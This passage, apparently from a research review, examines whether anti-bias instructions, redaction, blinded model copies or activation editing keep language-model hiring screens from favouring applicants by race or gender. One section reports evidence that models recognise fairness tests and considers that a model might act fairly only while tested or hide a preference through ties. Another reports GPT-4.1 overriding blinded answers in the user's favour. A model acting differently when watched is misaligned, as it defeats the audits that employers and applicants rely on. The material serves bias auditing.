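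Ties are also a poor explanation for why Vohra and Ravikiran's results conflict with Lukk's. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that forcing the models to rank may have caused part of the original reversal. Lukk's ranking task did forbid ties, and the analysis discarded tied answers as invalid, but restoring them moved the race estimates by at most 0.002 positions. Ties were also extremely rare when the requests described different situations, and the penalty for Asian names was larger for those requests than for identical ones.

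The quality of the competing applications is a more promising explanation. Lukk wrote requests that were meant to be roughly interchangeable, so a slight preference for a name could change their order. Vohra and Ravikiran mixed strong and weak applications in each set, and a name is unlikely to lift a weak applicant over a strong one. They also reran Lukk's original requests on their five models and got effects in the same directions (−0.064 positions and +0.193 points). Both intervals include zero, so this only weakly suggests that the materials matter more than the models.

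A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would test current models on a large set of real résumés near the cutoff, with and without a company description, and with and without an instruction to ignore the protected attribute. The company description might produce the gap needed to test obedience, and the same résumés would then show whether the instruction removes it.

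## What a passed name-swap test leaves unproven

Suppose a deployer runs such an experiment and finds that, with the ignore instruction in the prompt, the gap between Black-coded and White-coded names falls within the margin. This result describes how the model responded to one set of names in a test. In ordinary use, applications aren't matched copies, and they can reveal an applicant's race in many ways besides the name.

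### Models can often recognize the test

If a model can detect a bias test, it might treat names alike during the test and differently afterward. Vohra and Ravikiran tried to measure how often their five models could detect one. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had already received and asked what the request was for. In some sessions the model chose from five answers, one of which was that the request was a test of fairness or demographic bias. In others it answered in its own words.

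The table shows the results for the ranking task, in which a model saw four applications together and could rank them equally.

| What differed among the four applications | Called a fairness test, own words | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Ranked as ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race signaled by the name | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| A hobby or neighborhood | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Race and the quality of the application | 2% | 70% | 0% |
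| Quality only, with names from one group | 5% | 74% | 0% |

The models nearly always recognized the transparent comparison, and varying the quality of the applications disguised it well. The multiple-choice question greatly overstated how often models recognized a comparison. Its figure was 74 percent even for sets in which every name came from the same group, so many models must have picked the answer because they saw it on the list. A keyword rule sorted the answers to the open question, and nobody checked it against human judgment. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the open-question figure as a lower bound and the multiple-choice figure as an upper bound.

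The simpler explanation for the ties is that the applications were equally good and the prompt allowed ties. A model that spots a bias test could also rank everyone equally to hide a preference for one race, but the same models tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, where there was no racial preference to hide.

That doesn't rule out concealment, because the models called the hobby sets bias tests just as often, and recognizing a test could have caused the ties in both cases. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need equally good applications that don't look like a test, and Vohra and Ravikiran had none.

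Recognition is unlikely to explain the low bias estimates, though. Those estimates come from the disguised sets and from applications that the models judged one at a time. When asked openly about the single applications, the models never described them as fairness tests.

An ignore instruction could change that, because a sentence about race might make even a single application look like a bias test. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts contained such a sentence. If the deployer keeps it in the prompt after the test, though, it will have the same effect on real applications. The problem is clues that appear only in the test, such as invented résumés or four copies of the same file. A tester can avoid most of them by using real applications, the employer's actual prompt and a separate request for each file.

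Karvonen and Marks also looked for signs of bias inside models that seemed neutral in simple tests. They traced which internal features affected the yes-or-no answer. Models with more features related to race or gender tended to show larger gaps once the prompt became realistic. The researchers call this result only suggestive because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. They also tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but the results were inconsistent.

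### A college can reveal what the missing name would have

A model can respond to race even when the résumé has no name. Several did when Karvonen and Marks gave anonymized résumés an "Affiliations" line listing a college alumni network. They paired each historically Black college with another college in the same city and of broadly similar academic standing (Howard with Georgetown, and Morehouse with Emory).

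The table compares the results with those for names. Every prompt included Meta's company description and an anti-bias instruction. All the gaps favor Black applicants or the historically Black colleges.

| Model | Names, average gap (points) | Colleges, average gap (points) | Colleges, under the statement of principles (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
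| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

The last column matters because the statement of principles is the only one of the four instructions that mentions this kind of clue. It prohibits assumptions "whether based on names, affiliations, or identity signals", and "affiliations" was the label on the added line. Yet in all four models, the college gap was slightly larger under this statement than the average under the other three instructions, though the differences are small enough to be chance. The gap remained under the statement, which may still have reduced it.

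Karvonen and Marks used unrelated texts to identify patterns inside the models associated with race and gender. When they neutralized those patterns, the average college gap shrank to about 2 points or less in every model. This is their best evidence that race was involved, and not just prestige or location.

The two models with large college gaps also had large name gaps, so a name-swap test would have caught them. The experiment found no model that passed on names but failed on colleges. It does show that an employer can't fix the problem just by deleting the name.

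### De-identified résumés still contain demographic clues

Chen and Xiao measured how much a model can infer from an anonymized résumé. An earlier paper, *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had attributed such inferences mainly to the languages applicants listed. An employer could easily delete that field, so Chen and Xiao gave every résumé the same entry, professional proficiency in English, and checked what a model could infer from the rest of the text.

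They wrote 31 versions of each of their 20 résumés. One had no cultural clues. The other 30 covered five backgrounds, with two separately written texts for each background at each of three levels: explicit clues, clues from community involvement, and subtle clues. The researchers then gave each model one résumé at a time and asked for the applicant's background, allowing "cannot determine" as an answer.

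The models named the intended background 75.7 percent of the time. They were always right with the explicit clues, but with the subtle ones the rate ranged from 8.6 percent for one model to 69 percent for another. The overall figure therefore depends on how many explicit clues the researchers wrote, and it doesn't measure how often a model would guess a real applicant's background. The results for subtle clues are more informative because they show that some models can infer a background from very little information, while others mostly can't.

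A model can infer an applicant's background without using it. In the same study, the clues had no detectable effect on how the models scored or shortlisted applicants, although most of the models shortlisted everyone. If a model can guess an applicant's race, that guess could bias its decisions, but a tester still has to check whether it does.

In an older study, *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) trained classifiers to predict gender from résumés that applicants had sent to eight US technology firms. They matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar skills, education and experience. They scored each classifier by how often it could tell a randomly chosen man's résumé from a randomly chosen woman's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

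A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.85 on the full résumés and 0.75 after the researchers removed names, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies. A more capable language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. The clues it used included "scout" and "forklift" for men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley" for women. "Grace" and "Hopper" also ranked high for women, probably because of the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing.

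The researchers then deleted the most revealing words, thousands at a time. They could bring the score down to about 0.7 before a separate screening model became worse at predicting which applicants had received callbacks from the firms. That decline could mean that some gender clues also carry information about an applicant's suitability. It could also mean that recruiters had favored men, since removing the signs of gender would then make their decisions harder to predict without removing anything an employer ought to know.

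### When a proxy is also a qualification

It is usually unclear whether an instruction to ignore race also covers clues to race, such as a degree from Howard University. A model could decide not to infer race from the degree but still count it as education. Or it might not let the college affect the decision at all, which would discard information the employer wants. The blinded baseline doesn't settle this, because the tester has to decide whether to remove the college along with the name.

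Whether a trait is a qualification or a proxy for a protected attribute depends partly on the job. Fluent Spanish is a qualification for someone who will serve Spanish-speaking customers. It looks much more like a proxy when the job doesn't call for it, as in the preference for Spanish speakers that Arcuschin and colleagues found. A degree is usually relevant to a job, but which alumni network an applicant belongs to rarely is.

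A tester can also check how a model uses a college by crossing it with the name. If the college matters only as a clue to race, it should matter much less when the name has already supplied that clue. These made-up pass rates show the pattern:

| | Howard | Georgetown | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No name** | 58% | 50% | 8 |
| **Black-coded name** | 60% | 59% | 1 |
| **White-coded name** | 50% | 49% | 1 |

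If the difference stayed near 8 points in every row, the model would probably be responding to something else about the colleges, or the names would be too weak a signal of the applicant's race.

Some inequality doesn't depend on the model inferring anything about the person. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, had three models repeatedly choose 10 social media posts from pools of 100. The posts came from 1,000 people whose demographics the researchers knew from a survey. Even when the models saw only the posts' text, they overrepresented authors aged 65 and over by 3.5 percentage points.

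Much of this disparity could come from the models' preference for posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7 percent of what the oldest authors wrote and 15.3 percent of what the youngest wrote. Once the models had the text and engagement figures, telling them each author's age, race and other characteristics changed little. A name swap holds the text constant, so it can't detect a disparity that comes from the text. Ranking posts is very different from hiring, but an employer's model could similarly favor certain topics or experiences, and an instruction to ignore age or race wouldn't clearly prohibit that.

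### What a name signals

Even as a test of how a model responds to names, a name swap depends on how well the names are chosen. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose theirs from birth records and then surveyed people about them. According to Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), they dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately common among African Americans but which respondents didn't associate with African Americans.

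A language model may not associate names with a protected attribute in the same way as people in a survey. Vohra and Ravikiran took their 40 names from a database that other researchers had validated with human raters, and they acknowledge that the gaps they found may have been small partly because their models associated the names with the attribute weakly or unevenly.

Suppose a model advances applicants 2 percentage points more often when it takes them to be Black than when it takes them to be White. If only 40 percent of the names in each group convey a race to the model and the rest have no effect, the measured gap will be about 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. The model would pass a large enough test with a margin of 1 point, even though an applicant whose résumé made their race obvious would still be subject to the full 2-point gap.

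Names can also suggest things other than race, such as low income or foreignness, and these associations can create a gap that has little to do with race or hide a racial one. If a model slightly favors applicants whose names suggest they are Black and slightly penalizes those whose names suggest they are poor, the two effects could cancel out when the test's Black-coded names suggest both.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked that no single name was responsible for their results. Leaving out any one of the 40 names shifted the main estimates by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. But if all the names for one group suggest a lower income than all the names for another, removing them one at a time won't reveal that difference. A tester could add names that vary in social class within each race and see whether class makes a difference. That would treat class as separate from race, which some scholars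 dispute.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Name-swap tests rely on a common idea of discrimination, that someone was treated worse because of race if the outcome would have been different had their race been different. US courts use a similar test. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court decision on sex discrimination, under which judges are to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

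The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that no two applicants can be identical except for race. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) starts from the widely held view that race is a social construct. On this view, being Black in the United States is a position in a system of meanings that slavery, segregation and other institutions created, rather than a physical trait like freckles. Those meanings affect how people interpret almost everything else about a person, so on her account, changing someone's race also changes what their other characteristics mean.

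Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a researcher who puts the same high school diploma on a Black applicant's résumé and a White applicant's. Because segregation left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, an employer may assume that the diplomas represent different educations. The researcher could specify a well-known, mostly White school for both, but attending it might suggest something different about a Black student than about a White one. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present a credential. Researchers have to decide what would make two applicants comparable, which requires knowledge of society and a judgment about fairness.

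One reply is that researchers can study how a decision-maker responds to perceiving someone's race without changing that person's race. Kohler-Hausmann answers that a decision-maker doesn't first see a neutral list of credentials and then add a race to it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) develop this answer in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, using the example of social class. If perceiving someone as Black partly consists of assuming things about their class, then holding class constant removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If class is separate, failing to hold it constant mixes the effect of class into the measurement. Statistics can't determine which is right, so a tester who matches names on income has already assumed that class is separate.

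Weinberger defends the tests by arguing that an audit changes a signal of race, not race itself. The tester replaces the name on an application with one the applicant would plausibly have had if they belonged to another group, then checks whether the outcome changes. Weinberger compares this to telling buyers that a genuine painting is a forgery. Their offers show how much authenticity matters to them, even though the painting is still genuine. The experiment is meaningful even though the value of authenticity is also a social construct.

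This is a convincing defense of name swaps as a way to detect unequal treatment. Someone still has to judge which signals count as signals of race, and Weinberger accepts that this is partly a social and moral question. Kohler-Hausmann also considers audits valuable, though she thinks they don't isolate the effect of race alone. In her view, they are persuasive because most people agree that the applicants in them deserve the same outcome.

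Mossé and colleagues propose making the judgment explicit. They treat race as a high-level description of many lower-level features, much as "red" covers both crimson and scarlet. A researcher lists the features that make up race for the purposes of the study, so that critics can challenge the list, and then tests what happens when those features change. A preference for Howard alumni counts as an effect of race if the list includes the college as well as the name, but not if it omits the college.

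Their framework also suggests checking whether the features on the list have similar effects, since talking about a single effect of race makes most sense when they do. Mistral's average gap was 4 points larger for names than for colleges, so a tester who reported only one of these gaps as "the effect of race" would leave out that difference.

Kohler-Hausmann's example is less of a problem for the narrower question of whether a model follows an instruction to ignore a protected attribute. If a model values the same diploma less under a Black-coded name, the name has influenced the decision, which the instruction prohibited. A tester doesn't have to separate a direct reaction to the name from a changed interpretation of the diploma, because both are failures to ignore the name. The objection still applies to the choice of signals and to any claim that treating identical files identically is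 enough for fairness.

### What a pass certifies

In the earlier example, 5,000 pairs produced a gap of 0.2 points and the model passed with a margin of 1 point. If the prompt contained an ignore instruction, the deployer could say that this version of the model, given this prompt and asked for a yes or no, treated these two sets of names alike to within 1 point on average, on applications like the ones in the test. The result alone wouldn't show that the instruction caused the similar treatment.

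A passed name-swap test may no longer hold if the model or prompt changes, so a new version of the model needs a new test, as does a prompt with a company description added. Passing the test with names also doesn't show that the model ignores the attribute when a college, dialect or photograph signals it.

The evidence from a name-swap test can be much weaker when the model returns its answers in a different format. Companies often connect a model to other software through function calls, in which the model fills in a structured form instead of writing text. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their hiring decisions this way and concluded that it changed nothing. With text answers, the 95 percent interval for the callback gap between Black and White names was less than a point wide. With function calls, the gap was +1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +4.2. That result is compatible with no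 gap but also with a gap of 4 points, so an employer that uses function calls couldn't rely on it to show that the gap is within 1 point.

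## What to use when the instruction is not enough

If names still affect decisions despite an instruction to ignore the protected attribute, a deployer can try other wordings, but it would have to test each one on its own model and prompt. It could also use a method that doesn't rely on an instruction. The main alternatives differ in what they guarantee and how much access to the model they need.

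| Method | What it guarantees | Access needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute from the file | The removed text can't affect the decision | The input only | Other clues remain, or useful information goes too |
| Let the model consult a blinded copy of itself | The copy's answer doesn't depend on anything the model left out | An interface that lets the model call tools | The model doesn't ask, leaves clues in, or overrides the answer |
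| Edit the model's internal representations | The groups no longer differ on one internal measure | The model's weights | The attribute survives in another form, or the model's standards shift |
| Have a person review the result | Nothing | None | The reviewer follows the model |

### Removing the attribute before the model sees the file

If software deletes the name before sending an application to the model, two applications that differ only in the name become identical. The name then can't affect the decision, whatever the model or prompt, but this guarantee covers only the deleted text.

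Hoffstedde and colleagues automated this step with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-source program that finds personal information. It replaced every name in their Japanese résumés with a placeholder. In the four models they could analyze, women scored 0.139 points higher than men when names were visible, and redaction removed 0.135 points of that gap. This result was almost guaranteed, because the redacted male and female files were identical and any remaining difference had to be noise. GPT-4o's frequent refusals are a more useful finding, because they give deployers a reason to test their placeholder on the model they plan to use.

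Real applications are harder to redact than test files. In *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues removed names, colleges, titles and pronouns from the teaching applications, along with references to a spouse, children or ethnic background, working partly by hand. They trained a simple classifier to predict each applicant's race and gender from the résumé and interview transcript. It did about as well on the redacted applications as on the originals. The researchers point out that a past job can be strongly associated with one gender, and a dialect with one ethnic group.

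Redaction also made little difference to GPT-3.5's adverse impact ratios, which divide one group's hiring rate by another's. The ratios were near parity at the lowest hiring cutoff, with some evidence of disparities at higher ones. These results don't show that GPT-3.5 inferred applicants' race, because the applicants were real people with different qualifications. An employer worried about disparate impact needs something other than redaction.

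Testing is needed to find out whether the leftover clues matter. Chen and Xiao found that such clues had no detectable effect on scores, but the models in *Small Changes, Big Impact* favored anonymized résumés whose languages and hobbies suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man.

A school or employer that redacts files should redact all of them. In Popov's grading experiment, files with a person's name tended to get higher marks than files without one, so redacting only some files could put the anonymous students at a disadvantage.

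### Letting the model ask a blinded copy

Redacting in advance requires someone to know what to remove. In an open-ended conversation, a user might mention an applicant's race in passing, with no filter set up to remove it. Christian and Mazor tried having the model do the redaction itself. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 a tool (a function that a model can call while working on an answer) that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returned its reply. They described the tool as a way for the model to test how it would respond "without previous context", and didn't mention bias or redaction in the description.

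The researchers then gave each model their scenarios about race and gender and recorded how often it used the tool. They also checked the prompts each model wrote for gendered pronouns, which would reveal the person's gender to the copy.

| Instruction | Qwen made the call | Qwen's calls with gendered pronouns | GPT-4.1 made the call | GPT-4.1's calls with gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
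| None | 0% | – | 3% | – |
| "Do not discriminate" | 1% | – | 0% | – |
| "Ignore" | 30% | 78% | 24% | 33% |
| "If you didn't know" | 8% | 65% | 35% | 18% |

GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in its calls under the last two instructions. Qwen stated race in 7 to 8 percent of its calls and gender in 10 to 16 percent. Sometimes a model sent the copy the facts without the question, even though the copy couldn't see the conversation.

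Multiplying the two rates gives a better idea of how often the method worked unaided. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 made a call without gendered pronouns in at most 0.24 × 0.67, or about 16 percent, of cases. The figure for Qwen is about 7 percent. With the wording "if you didn't know", the figures are 29 percent for GPT-4.1 and 3 percent for Qwen.

To find out what models do with a good blinded answer, Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted call themselves and inserted the copy's "yes" or "no" into the conversation. Let *q* be the probability that the blinded copy answers "yes". Let *a* be the probability that the model answers "yes" after a "yes" from the copy, and *c* the probability that it does so after a "no". The overall probability of a "yes" is then

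P(yes) = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *c*.

For example, if the blinded copy answers "yes" 73 percent of the time and the model agrees with either answer 95 percent of the time, the final probability of a "yes" is 0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.05, or about 71 percent, which is close to the copy's 73 percent.

Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer. Under all three instructions, their average distance from blind was smaller than with no instruction and no tool. The same instructions without the tool had increased it. No significant preference for any race or gender remained. These are the best results of any method Christian and Mazor tried, but they depend on a correctly redacted call, which the models seldom produced on their own. The researchers suggest that better tool descriptions or further training might help.

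An obvious objection to this arrangement is that once the software has a properly blinded answer, it could just use that answer without letting the unblinded model change it.

The objection is right for a standard résumé screen, because the second step adds risk and no benefit. The tool makes more sense when nobody can say in advance what to remove, or when the full file contains information legitimately needed for the decision.

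The tool also leaves a record. The model's request to the copy and the copy's reply are both ordinary text, so an auditor can search the request for names and pronouns and compare the reply with the final decision. A written explanation can't be checked this way. In the disputes between a user and another person, GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded answer 79 percent of the time, but more often when that answer favored the user (83 percent) than when it didn't (76 percent). Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly biased. The log shows that the model had the blinded answer and departed from it more often when it didn't favor the user, but not why. If the model doesn't make the call, there is no log.

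### Editing the model's internal representations

As a model processes text, each layer represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks changed these numbers directly, using a method called affine concept editing. For race, it works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on texts about White people and texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages **r**₊ and **r**₋.
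2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescale the list to length 1. The result, **u**, is a direction that separates the groups.
3. Measure how far each average lies along that direction and take the midpoint: *b* = (**r**₊ · **u** + **r**₋ · **u**) / 2.
4. When the model reads a new application, move every activation **v** to the midpoint: **v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**.

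Suppose the White average lies at 3 along the direction and the Black average at 1, so the midpoint is 2. An activation at 3.2 moves down by 1.2 and one at 0.7 moves up by 1.3, so both end up at 2. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to the direction. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for race and gender together. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

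They found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' short artificial scenarios, then tested the edit on real résumés with company details in the prompt. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, compared with up to 11.6 before. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college. The prompts still contained an anti-bias instruction, so these results show the combined effect of the edit and an instruction.

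To check for damage, the researchers gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They also compared pass rates before and after the edit.

| Model | Race gap before the edit (points) | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 |
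| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in pass rate mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 10-point race gap by raising White applicants to the Black applicants' rate would lift the average by about 5 points, and closing an equally large gender gap would add another 5. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient with everyone, a shift that a comparison with the blinded baseline would reveal. Leniency doesn't explain why the gap closed, though, because by the approximation used earlier for GPT-4o, the higher pass rate alone would have reduced a 10.3-point gap only to about 9.

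A small gap also doesn't mean that the model has lost the information. The edit works along a single direction. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) explain in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that linear methods protect only against linear classifiers, so a more flexible classifier may still recover the attribute from the edited numbers. Their method trains one network to produce a representation without the attribute and another to rebuild the original from that representation plus the attribute. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the representation is statistically independent of the attribute, no classifier can recover the attribute and nothing else has been lost. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. A degree from Howard University violates that assumption because it is both a qualification and a clue to race.

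### An edit may not transfer to a new prompt

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less success with two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models made yes-or-no decisions about invented college or job applicants, based on a name and a few qualifications such as grades or years of experience.

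The bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) a profile receives under Asian, Black, Latino and White names, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, 43 if one differs, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's score of 13.5 for admissions therefore means that roughly 27 to 31 percent of profiles received a different decision depending on which group's name was used.

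Instructions worked poorly. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring score from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling it that it was "very important" to leave demographics out of the decision lowered the score to zero, because the model then rejected everyone.

Nguyen and Tan next searched the activations for a set of directions that carried race. Copying the part of the activation along those directions from one applicant to another should change the decision as swapping their names would. For Gemma, it did so in up to 85 percent of test cases. They then replaced that part with its average over all races, which cut the score by 57 percent for admissions and 38 percent for hiring. For LLaMA, the method helped with admissions but not hiring.

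The harder test was to take the directions found for admissions and use them elsewhere:

| New setting for Gemma | Score before | Score after | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 |
| Same facts in a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 |
| Race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 |

All three scores fell, but with the bulleted list the model passed only about 4 percent of applicants, which left little room for inequality. When the prompt stated race explicitly, averaging the entire activation did about as well. Even the transfer to hiring is less impressive than it looks, because deleting a random set of directions lowered that score to 4.0. Transfer was even weaker in LLaMA.

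Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and deliberately took their directions from very different texts. Their edit still worked after a much bigger change than a switch to bullet points. This could be because their models were larger, or because they edited one direction per attribute at every layer and word, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of directions at one layer and only at the end of the prompt. It's hard to tell without testing both methods on the same model. A deployer that edits activations should rerun its audit, including the overall pass rate, whenever the prompt changes.

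### Human reviewers tend to follow the model

In a survey cited by a University of Washington article, 80 percent of organizations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 528 online participants that tested whether reviewers correct a biased model.

Each participant saw a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had to favor one group unless they picked the unqualified candidate, and the researchers discarded trials where they did. Participants did this once without recommendations and three times with them. The researchers simulated the recommendations so they could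 set the level of bias, and based the moderate level on the behavior of three real embedding models.

The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Recommendations | Recommendations favored White men | Reviewers favored White men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White men | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward White men | 100% | 90% |
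| Moderate bias toward the other men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward the other men | 0% | 9% |

Reviewers reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices substantially toward them.

The reviewers had little reason to disagree with any particular recommendation, because the qualified candidates were about equally good. They were also not professional recruiters, and nothing was at stake for them. A recruiter might well overrule a model that recommended someone plainly worse. But a real model's bias would usually be harder to spot than the one in this experiment, because someone reading five applications can't see a gap of 3 points over thousands.

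The university's article reports that bias dropped 13 percent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. The paper's evidence is weaker, because the order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant. For high-status jobs, the trend was toward choosing more Black and Hispanic men. That could offset a model's bias in favor of White men, but it would add to the bias in favor of Black applicants that several audits have found in newer models.

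### With only a commercial interface

Companies that sell access to closed models don't let customers edit activations. Hoffstedde and colleagues name instructions and redaction as the practical options for these customers. Christian and Mazor's method is a third option, since it only requires sending prompts.

For routine screening, the best choice is ordinary software that redacts each file, sends it to the model in a new conversation and uses the model's answer. Someone with only a chat window can do the same by hand, as long as the original file never enters that conversation. Neither method relies on the model to request a blinded answer, write a clean prompt or accept the result.

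Some decisions need the attribute to stay visible, as when a patient's sex affects a diagnosis. The deployer can then run the file both ways, repeat each run to rule out chance, and send disagreements to a person. This at least doubles the number of requests. The reviewer should probably record a judgment before seeing either answer, because participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment chose evenly when they had no recommendation. However, the experiment didn't have participants judge résumés first and then see recommendations for the same ones.

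An ignore instruction can still be useful alongside a blinded copy. It raised GPT-4.1's use of the tool from 3 percent to between 24 and 35 percent, depending on the wording, and both models deferred to the copy more with an instruction than without one. "Do not discriminate" did not increase tool use, so the instruction should tell the model to disregard the information.

A deployer that wants to edit activations has to switch to an open-weight model and run it on hardware it controls. The new model may favor different groups, so the deployer would have to measure the gap again before deciding whether the model needs editing.
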